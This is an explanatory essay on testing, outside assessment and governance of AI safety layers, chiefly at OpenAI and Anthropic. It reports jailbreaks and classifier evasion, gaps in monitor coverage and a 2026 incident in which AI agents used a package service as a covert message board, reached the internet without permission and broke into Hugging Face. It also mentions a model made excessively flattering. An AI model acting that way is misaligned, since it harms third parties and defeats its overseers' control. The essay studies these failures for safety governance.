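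Shared blind spots probably do more damage to a safety layer. Engineers who never thought of hiding a request inside a table of figures will leave that trick out of both the training data and the test. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences, several of them filters, against jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads). Most of the developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of the defences more than 90 percent of the time. The developers had mainly tried existing attacks, while a determined attacker studies the defence first.

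Builders also choose what to measure. In the invented company with 100 million requests a day, only 1,000 were harmful, so a classifier that blocked nothing would be 99.999 percent accurate. Few engineers would present that figure as evidence that the classifier works, but subtler choices are easy to defend. A false-positive rate measured on all traffic will be tiny because most people never ask about biology, while the rate among biologists could be hundreds of times higher. Both figures would be true, and a team that wants to launch will probably prefer the lower one.

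### Hidden tests and both error rates

A hidden test set deals with the tuning problem. A tester outside the building team writes the prompts, decides which ones the layer should block, and stores them where the builders can't read them. The builders submit a version and get back only its overall error rates. Each result still reveals a little about the test, and a team that submits 20 versions and keeps the best has tuned its layer to the test again. The tester therefore has to limit submissions and replace the prompts regularly. The builders also need to see some of the layer's errors to fix them, so the tester can release those prompts and remove them from the test.

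The test has to be large. If a safety layer misses none of 300 harmful prompts, its true miss rate could still be as high as 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With no misses, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts. This calculation also assumes that future attacks will resemble the test prompts, and attackers will try to find ones that don't.

A company also needs red-teamers who did not build the layer. They should attack the version about to go live, set to the threshold it will use. They need enough time to learn how the layer works. A red team that gets an early version for two days will find the obvious gaps, and the company may wrongly take the short list of findings as evidence that the layer is sound.

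Whoever runs the tests should report misses and false positives together, for the same version and threshold, because a layer can get a perfect score on one of them by blocking everything or nothing. One simple rule is to fix the false-positive rate in advance, say at 0.1 percent of ordinary traffic, and compare versions by their misses. A separate false-positive rate for the users most likely to be refused, such as nurses or security engineers, would help reveal problems that the average can hide.

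### Effective challenge at banks

Banks have had to arrange this kind of testing for years because they use statistical models to price loans and estimate losses, and a wrong model can cost billions. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, two US bank supervisors, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 11-7. Its central idea is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's weaknesses and get them fixed.

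According to SR 11-7, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. A tester whose bonus depends on the launch date has the wrong incentives. A tester who has never seen a jailbreak lacks competence, and one whose report launch reviewers don't have to read lacks influence. Separating testers from the developers mostly improves their incentives, but it doesn't make them more competent and may make them less so.

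The supervisors wanted people with no stake in a model's approval to validate it. They accepted that developers and users might be best placed to do some of the work, if an independent person reviewed it critically. Validation had three parts: checking that the model's design made sense, monitoring it in use, and comparing its predictions with what happened. The third is the hardest to apply to a safety layer because nobody observes most of the layer's misses.

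JPMorgan Chase had a separate model review group when it lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives in 2012. That January, the group had approved a new model for measuring the portfolio's risk, which roughly halved the reported risk. The bank's own 2013 *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force Regarding 2012 CIO Losses* found that a spreadsheet divided by the sum of two rates when the modeller had meant to divide by their average. It also found signs that the reviewers had hurried because the business unit was pressing for approval. Being in a separate department didn't protect them from that pressure, and they tested too little to catch the mistake.

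In April 2026 the two supervisors and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, which gives banks more freedom to match their checks to the risk. The new guidance leaves out generative AI, so it wouldn't cover the safety layer on a bank's chatbot.

### When two teams make the same mistakes

A second team adds protection only if it catches what the first team missed. If two layers each miss a share $p$ of harmful requests, and their misses have a correlation of $r$, then

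$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + r\,p(1-p)$$

A correlation of 0 means that a miss by one layer does not change the chance that the other misses too, and a correlation of 1 means that they always miss the same requests. With $p$ at 10 percent, both layers miss 1 percent of harmful requests at $r = 0$, 5.5 percent at $r = 0.5$ and 10 percent at $r = 1$, where the second layer catches nothing that the first misses. The same arithmetic applies to two teams of testers if $p$ is the chance that a team overlooks a given weakness.

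Lowering the correlation can reduce the joint miss rate more than improving either layer. With $r = 0.5$, halving both layers' miss rates to 5 percent reduces the joint rate from 5.5 to about 2.6 percent. Leaving the miss rates at 10 percent and lowering the correlation to 0.1 reduces it to 1.9 percent.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether people who work separately make different mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), they had students at two universities, each working alone, write 27 programs from the same specification, for a simplified system that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million randomly generated cases.

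The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 0.07 percent of cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, roughly ten times as often as if their failures had been independent. In two cases, eight programs failed together. Students who had never met had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

The correlation behind those results was small. An average pair of programs failed together on about 13 cases in a million, which corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.02. If failures had been independent, the pair would have failed together on about 0.5 cases in a million. When each component rarely fails, even a slight correlation accounts for nearly all joint failures.

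Redundancy still helped. A majority vote among three randomly chosen programs would have failed about 19 times less often than an average program. The experiment shows that having people work separately doesn't make their errors independent, but it used students and one small problem, so its numbers don't transfer to classifiers.

Language models may share even more of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. When two models both got a question wrong on one multiple-choice test, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture had more similar errors. More accurate models also made similar errors, even when their developers and architectures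 differed.

The 0.6 figure measures agreement on wrong quiz answers, not $r$ for two safety classifiers, so it should not be used in the formula. It does suggest that buying a classifier from another company provides less variety than one might expect. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, which is a related problem for testing.

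An AI company's safeguards team could easily build a layer whose failures are highly correlated with the model's. The team may fine-tune a small version of the company's own model on examples that another of its models wrote, then grade the results with a third. Moving the team's engineers to a different department would change none of this, and the company might gain little from the separation beyond a better-chosen threshold.

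The team could lower the correlation by starting from another developer's model, collecting attacks from people who haven't seen the existing examples, or giving the second layer a different input from the first. The last approach worked for Cunningham and colleagues' probe, even though the same company built both the probe and the text classifier used with it.

Attackers raise the correlation between the two layers' misses again, because someone who gets past the first layer will keep rewording the request until it gets past the second as well. A test on stored conversations measures only how often both layers happen to miss the same request, so it leaves out this rewording. A company should therefore have red-teamers attack the combined system instead of multiplying the layers' separate miss rates.

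### Government testers and Anthropic's classifiers

People from another organisation can find mistakes that a whole company shares, because they have different training and different sources of attacks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested the company's constitutional classifiers. Both tested several versions of the classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before launch, and they continued afterwards. CAISI later tested the safeguards on Fable 5 as well.

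Anthropic gave the testers much more than a customer gets:

- prototypes of safeguards that had not yet gone live
- models at every level of protection, from none to the full set, so that testers could develop an attack on an unguarded model and then refine it
- descriptions of the safeguards' design, known weaknesses and the detailed content policy, including specific prohibited requests
- the classifiers' scores, which showed testers how close each attempt had come

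The testers fooled early classifiers by planting misleading statements in the text and found several ways to disguise harmful requests. They also built a system that improved attacks automatically. Anthropic patched some of the gaps one at a time. One jailbreak worked on a wide range of requests, and the company restructured the safeguards in response because a patch would have left them open to similar attacks.

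This is good evidence that outside testers find what builders overlook, although it comes from the company that arranged the tests. Anthropic doesn't say how many vulnerabilities the testers found or compare them with what its own red-teamers found in the same period. The testers' deep access also makes the results harder to interpret. An ordinary attacker, who can't see the classifier's scores, might have taken much longer to develop the same attack, so the attack reveals a real gap but doesn't show how likely anyone was to find it.

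Governments know things about weapons and hostile states that companies don't, and a safeguards team can't get that knowledge just by hiring. But the arrangement was voluntary. Anthropic chose which versions to share, and the agencies' role was to report weaknesses for the company to fix.

Outside testing can create risks. OpenAI disclosed incidents in which its models reached the public internet during cybersecurity evaluations run by third parties, including the UK institute. The testers were using models with reduced safeguards, which they often need to measure what a model can do. Every outside organisation that receives such a model needs somewhere safe to run it.

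### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Most outside evaluators have tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing misses too much. A model can do damage while a company is still using it internally, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to an alert. An evaluator who can only send prompts to the finished model cannot examine those procedures or what the model did during internal use.

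In September, after Anthropic promised to host independent evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access" too. On November 16, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research studies whether models scheme against their developers, and METR measures what AI agents can do and what risks they pose. Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that investigates model behaviour, and Goodfire studies models' internal activity.

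| Organisation | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that monitors missed; probably a second test of the monitors | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run |
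| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December; one public report |
| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

METR's work is the closest to testing a safety layer, because it includes looking for what the monitors missed. Transluce will examine the company's tests, which is useful because if a test for deception doesn't detect deception, every monitor and model that passed it has to be checked again.

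Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce's staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also see selected evaluations, many transcripts and documents from OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI decides whether to grant further requests, but Transluce may publish what it asked for and what the company refused. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

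If Transluce and OpenAI disagree, Transluce first approaches its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which it may also contact directly. The committee gets the complete report, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version. This meets part of IEEE's condition of managerial independence, because the findings reach someone above the people whose work Transluce is assessing.

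The terms only partly guard against conflicts of interest. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded staff and can screen them for conflicts and security. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing and provides equipment and a workspace. METR also takes no money for its risk assessments but accepts access and free use of models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Refusing payment has some value, given how Gujarat's auditors behaved when the plants paid them, but both organisations still depend on the company for access.

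Goodfire's position is less independent. Mowshowitz (2026), in the commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work. That work may be good engineering help, but a team that writes mainly for the model builders does a different job from an assessor who reports to the public.

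OpenAI has loosened its control over what assessors can publish. Contracts excerpted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required assessors to get the company's written approval before any publication. Transluce now has editorial control of its report, though OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information. Apollo Research adds, in terms quoted by Mowshowitz, that OpenAI may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Both assessors can explain how redactions affected their conclusions. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a working jailbreak, as long as it is limited.

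Two restrictions could keep the public from learning much of what the assessors find. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although internal use is one of the main reasons for embedding assessors. Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal.

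Critics focused on access to people. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who thinks a monitor is failing might well keep quiet, especially a month after the company dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute that involved contact with METR. OpenAI told NPR that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

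By early December, Apollo Research's head of research, Alex Meinke, had complained publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had listed four areas, from training to internal use, so the narrower reading would leave out much of the plan. Outsiders can't yet tell who is right, but they know about the dispute only because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain its working conditions.

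### What insiders and outsiders can each check

Outsiders are better placed to check the company's judgement. An internal tester can report that a classifier misses 4 percent of attacks, but would find it awkward to tell the public that executives launched it anyway or described the result misleadingly. An outside organisation can also compare several companies. If the same attack gets past two developers' layers, each developer's staff would see only the failure in their own.

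Outsiders can also question a method that everyone inside takes for granted. When OpenAI prepared to release its open-weight gpt-oss models, it estimated the most harm an attacker could do by retraining them. Outside assessors reviewed that work instead of repeating it, because few had the resources to do so. According to OpenAI, some of their recommendations changed the final procedure. The company published its reasons for rejecting the others.

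An internal team can work faster than outside testers and knows more about the system's daily operation. It can test each new version of a classifier within hours, examine real conversations that privacy rules would keep from outsiders, and learn informally about planned changes to the log format. It also sees the system throughout the year. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter, which would be a large improvement on a six-week visit. But Anthropic can retrain and evaluate a classifier in an afternoon, so it could release dozens of versions between quarterly reports, and only people inside the company could test each one before its release.

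## Who decides when product and safety teams disagree

Testers' findings affect a launch only if someone is able and willing to act on them. Suppose that two days before a launch, testers find that a new biology classifier misses 4 percent of known attacks, twice the rate the company had planned for. The product team wants to launch anyway and fix the classifier next week. The outcome depends on which of four powers the safeguards team holds.

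If the team can only advise, it reports the 4 percent and recommends waiting, but whoever is in charge may go ahead anyway. If it can delay, it can hold the launch for a set time or until certain tests finish. If it can refuse, the classifier doesn't launch until the team agrees or someone more senior overrules it. The power to halt applies to a system already running, and an engineer may have to use it at night, within minutes, without reaching an executive.

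A company can sensibly give the power to halt a model and the power to block a launch to different people. It might let a junior engineer halt a model at 3 a.m. but give that engineer no say in launches, because a mistaken halt interrupts service for an hour, while mistakenly blocking a launch could cost months of revenue. The company also needs to decide who can restart the model, because if a product manager can lift a halt five minutes later, the engineer's decision is little more than advice.

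### The Safety Advisory Group

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's decision rules for models that could contribute to severe harm, which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. The group can recommend a launch, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. The chief executive or a designee then decides and accepts any remaining risk.

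The group therefore has the power to advise. It can ask for more evidence, but it has no ability to "filibuster", because the framework lets the leadership decide without it. The leadership also appoints the group's chair and members, for one-year terms that it can renew. The group does make the final decision on whether an ambiguous case falls under the framework, which could matter a good deal because a model outside the framework needs no safeguards report.

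OpenAI's board of directors can reverse the leadership's decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can review them and demand information. Peters reported in The Verge in September 2024 that the committee, along with the full board, could also delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The power to refuse a release therefore lies with the chief executive and a board that relies on the company's leaders to brief it. Other developers also refer the hardest cases to more senior decision-makers. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison on the forum LessWrong, Google DeepMind's internal councils approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold, and Anthropic can escalate high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board.

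OpenAI's later rules have changed what must happen before a decision more than who makes it. The May 2026 governance framework covered legal duties in California and the EU. From August, the company added monitoring requirements, safety documents and more reviews. For GPT-6 Astra, the group still made a recommendation and the leadership decided.

### Three disputes over launches

OpenAI's first framework was less than six months old when the company launched GPT-4o in May 2024. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed the model's safety tests into about a week to keep to the launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. Some employees thought the company had failed the first real test of its process. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In the system card it published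 in August, OpenAI rated the model's overall risk as medium, a level at which the framework allowed release.

A longer test might therefore have led to the same decision. But a team that can only advise needs enough time to form an opinion, and the launch date determined how much time it had. A rule guaranteeing at least, say, three weeks between a model's final version and its launch would have given the team a modest power to delay, without anyone having to argue for it under pressure.

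An earlier dispute concerned the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body that was supposed to approve powerful models from OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, before release. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used the model, then confirmed that some had. Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), says that Altman told OpenAI's directors the safety board had approved three changes to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. After an outside law firm investigated Altman's brief removal in 2023, OpenAI said the directors had acted because they had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety.

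Whatever Altman intended, the joint board apparently had formal power to refuse a release, but engineers could still release a model without its approval. xAI had the same weakness when an employee bypassed its review of Grok's prompt. A deployment system that rejects any model without a recorded approval would have helped enforce the board's refusal.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o and made it far too flattering. OpenAI reported that May that the update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and launched the update because the other results were good. It began to withdraw the update three days later and called the launch the wrong decision. In November 2025 the New York Times gave a less forgiving account, citing sources who said that a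 team responsible for the model's behaviour had noticed the flattery and discussed it internally, and that the trial had shown that users of the new version were more likely to come back each day.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the metrics are good. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions and to let some volunteers try updates early. The first change is the largest because it lets concerns that were previously only advice block a launch. Someone still has to judge whether "slightly off" is bad enough to do so, and if that person is accountable for daily user numbers, they may overrule the testers again.

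### The evaluations that OpenAI did not monitor

A company also makes a safety decision when it chooses where a safety layer will run, because a monitor that isn't connected raises no alerts for anyone to overrule. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began in a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such work because they would have spoiled the measurement. It also ran the test without the monitors that check a model's reasoning and actions, although monitoring without blocking would not have lowered the scores.

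OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the monitors covered many of the company's largest training runs and most internal use of coding agents, because it had concentrated on the workloads it considered highest-risk. Somebody therefore ranked a test of hacking skills, run with the usual safeguards off, as lower risk than everyday coding by OpenAI's staff. The company's accounts don't name the person or team that made this choice. Leaving a workload out of monitoring has the same effect as switching the monitor off for it, but a company that requires approval to switch a monitor off may not require approval to leave a workload out.

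People did notice warning signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent passing messages to other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, and the responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory, a service for installing software packages, as a message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required". A week later, the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and the evaluations resumed on July 7. Agents were back on the internet the next day and broke into Hugging Face's systems on July 11.

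The June advice is more understandable than it looks, because the tool had detected a program probing a network for openings, which is roughly what a hacking test should produce. The failure to pass on information is harder to excuse. OpenAI reports that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board, though responders had identified it eight days before the company opened its July investigation. Those leaders then let the evaluations restart without knowing about the board.

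Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several signals and failed to act on them, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) described significant gaps in monitoring and governance. The LessWrong commentary *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* said that the models had increasingly probed their surroundings during training and that this "was not that hidden". OpenAI accepts that some early signs should have led to a faster response, and adds that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents.

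OpenAI also estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is probably somewhat generous, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight to catch this sort of behaviour. Even so, the agents described their plans so openly in their written reasoning that a much weaker monitor might have caught them.

Outsiders have examined the models more closely than they have examined the managers. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand what the agents had done. Regulators may have no automatic right to learn more. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the work in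 the breach, which OpenAI never intended to release.

The incident complicates the case for either kind of ownership. OpenAI already had a security team separate from its researchers, with its own alerts, but that team did not stop the run in June. It lacked knowledge that another team had, and no rule made stopping the normal response. Giving the monitors to a separate team would have helped only if that team could also decide which workloads had to be monitored.

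### Stopping a run within half an hour

Under a rule OpenAI introduced in August, its monitors page the safety, security and research teams when they detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, the responders in June would have needed a reason to let the run continue, rather than a reason to stop it.

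This also helps settle disagreements. If a researcher thinks an alert is harmless and a security engineer doubts it, the teams have not conclusively shown that the alert is false, so on a strict reading they should pause. But the word "expected" allows some discretion, and the research team whose experiment would be paused helps make that judgement. In its August report, OpenAI was still working out who could make the larger decisions, including who could approve a restart, which may be the most important right to assign after the events of July 7.

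Half an hour is a short deadline for people, but agents can do a lot in that time. On July 11, the agents posted stolen Hugging Face credentials on their message board 26 minutes after first extracting secrets from one of its servers. OpenAI also has up to 30 minutes to send an alert after its monitoring detects a problem, so an hour could pass before anyone has to pause. The rule depends on monitors catching trouble early, as OpenAI thinks they would have in July. The company is also working on tools that would end an evaluation if the people it pages do not respond.

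OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November, presents a central system that can carry out a decision to stop work. It tracks every research workload in which a model produces output. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), describes how this works. Depending on the risk, a monitor either raises an alert or pauses the job itself. To stop a job, the monitor sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions briefly before checking them again.

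If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request until Control Room is working again. This is the fail-closed design that *Undercurrent* offers for probes. It protects against agents that attack the off switch, which is a reasonable precaution after July, but it also lets a fault in Control Room stop all of OpenAI's frontier research. The researchers will therefore care a lot about how reliable it is, and they may want exemptions from it.

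The person who decides whether a paused model can continue is sometimes the one with the most to gain from it continuing. For models that work on long tasks, OpenAI built a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user, who can review what happened and let the model continue if the alert was false. That is sensible if the model was about to delete the user's own files. But it would be a poor safeguard if the model was attacking someone else's server on the user's behalf, so OpenAI also needs the account-level controls that its safeguards staff operate.

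### Safety cases and release gates

Halting a run is a last resort, and companies would rather find problems before it begins. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). A safety case makes the builders responsible for showing why a system is safe, so a safeguards team doesn't have to prove that it is dangerous.

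OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, there should be structured safety documents covering technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of earlier incidents. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before, and it doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

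A safety case needs to be reviewed by someone with the power to reject it. Before an oil company can operate a platform in British waters, a regulator has to accept its safety case. At OpenAI, the company writes the case and, unless someone else now makes the final decision, its leadership also accepts it. A good safety case would still help the board and the embedded assessors, because they could challenge specific steps in the argument rather than a general impression that the model is safe.

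OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. During the research stage, the model trains without live internet access. The system automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days from September 20, after a research model gained limited internet access.

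Requiring approval before public release would not have stopped the model behind most of the July break-in, because OpenAI was never going to release it. Requiring approval before wider use by staff would probably not have helped either, since the model did the damage during research. The documents required before a training run continues, and the power to halt the run, apply earlier than any launch review.

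### Employees who object

A company can have good rules for handling advice and still discourage people from giving it. OpenAI's framework lets any employee raise concerns about violations and ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. But two events in autumn 2026 made some people question how safe it was to object.

On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported. The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said managers had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter,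 the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI maintained that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken". Digital Market Reports reported OpenAI's reply that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. The company could cite its costly pauses in August and September as evidence, but they don't resolve Robinson's complaint about culture. A company can pause when its leaders are worried and still mistreat employees who were worried before them.

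Outsiders can't settle the dispute over the dismissals without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policy allowed. A company that holds dangerous information has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle it. But if the managers who receive the criticism also decide what counts as mishandling, colleagues will find it hard to tell a dismissal for security reasons from retaliation. An investigator who reported to the board's committee, or to someone outside the company, would make either verdict easier to believe. Boeing's safety representatives had a similar problem because the company they were supposed to restrain also controlled their pay.

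### A veto or a limit agreed in advance

A safeguards team with a veto has to use it when doing so is hardest, after the launch date is public and hundreds of colleagues have finished their work. The head of the team may save the veto for a terrible case and let several bad ones pass. Companies can have the argument earlier by agreeing on a limit on acceptable risk before anyone knows which product it will delay.

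Google does this for the reliability of its services. Its engineers describe the method in the book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016). The people responsible for a product first choose a target, such as answering 99.9 percent of requests correctly. The remaining 0.1 percent is the error budget:

$$\text{error budget} = (1 - \text{target}) \times \text{total requests}$$

For a service that gets 3 billion requests a month, the budget is 3 million failed requests. If all the failures came from complete outages, that would be about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. A monitoring system counts the failures, so neither side has to trust the other's figures. While any budget remains, developers can release as often as they like. Once they have used it up, they stop releasing anything except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service is reliable enough again.

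A team that has spent 80 percent of its error budget by the middle of the month will want to test its next release carefully, because another outage would block its own work. The reliability engineers don't have to argue for caution, and they have no reason to object to a risky release when plenty of budget remains. If the two sides disagree about the budget calculation or what it requires, a person still decides. Google's sample policy sends such disputes to the chief technology officer.

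The Preparedness Framework contains a limit of this kind. If a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. On August 7, 2026, the company determined that Astra might have reached that level. Later that month it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development for safety reasons. A promise made more than a year earlier, when it required no sacrifice, probably made the pause easier to defend inside the company. The Hugging Face break-in had also caused widespread alarm, so the promise may not be the only reason.

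The same episode showed the weaknesses of agreed limits. In July, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) described a dispute over whether the models in the break-in had already crossed the Critical threshold. The definition requires a model to exploit flaws "of all severity levels", and one expert thought the flaws used against Hugging Face might not qualify. A critical capability is harder to recognise than a failed request, and people can argue about it for weeks.

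OpenAI also writes the specification that ends the halt, and its leadership can change the framework after hearing the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. Another clause lets the company lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. OpenAI would have to announce the change, remain stricter than the competitor, and judge that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased. These conditions are better than none, but the company would check most of them itself.

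A developer that stops at its own limit may fall behind its competitors. At the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits that all leading developers would share. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), each developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before crossing the next threshold, starting with how well people can monitor the model. The proposal leaves open where the threshold lies and what would count as passing.

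### Whether harm can be budgeted like downtime

An error budget works because failures are frequent, easy to count and about equally harmful. Wrong refusals by a safety layer fit that description fairly well. The invented company with 100 million requests a day could allow 500,000 wrong refusals a day and require the safeguards team to stop tightening the classifier when the count goes over that limit. User appeals and samples checked by reviewers would provide a usable count.

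Misses fit much less well. Suppose the company budgets 50 misses a day and, as before, one miss in a million leads to a disaster. Over a year, it has 18,250 misses, and the chance of at least one disaster is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{18{,}250} \approx 1.8\%$$

At 200 misses a day, the chance is about 7 percent. In most years the company would have no disaster at either level, so it would learn almost nothing from experience about which budget was right. A disaster could also happen on a day when the company was well within its budget. The company could then stop all releases for the rest of the month, but the victims would not recover by the start of the next month, as a website does after an outage.

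A slow website also mostly inconveniences people who chose to use it, and the company can refund them. The people a biological attack would kill never agreed to the budget. That is a good reason not to let a product team use up what remains of a budget for dangerous answers before a launch, but it isn't a reason to leave the budget unwritten, because any threshold short of blocking everything already allows some misses.

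Companies can set limits on things they can count before harm occurs. OpenAI's framework suggests several measures of whether safeguards work, including how quickly known jailbreaks are fixed and how quickly human reviewers respond. A company could add the share of planted harmful requests that get past the safeguards, or the share of AI agents' work that runs without a monitor. For instance, it might stop new training runs whenever more than 0.1 percent of agents' work in the past month was unmonitored. Under that rule, someone would have had to count the ExploitGym runs, even if nobody had guessed what the agents would do.

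An average would still hide the worst cases. If the unmonitored 0.1 percent consisted entirely of hacking tests with the safeguards off, the company would meet its target and keep nearly all of the risk. All such tests should be monitored. OpenAI adopted a similar rule in August, when it required monitoring for every evaluation in which its strongest models could use tools.

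## Where AI companies place their safety teams

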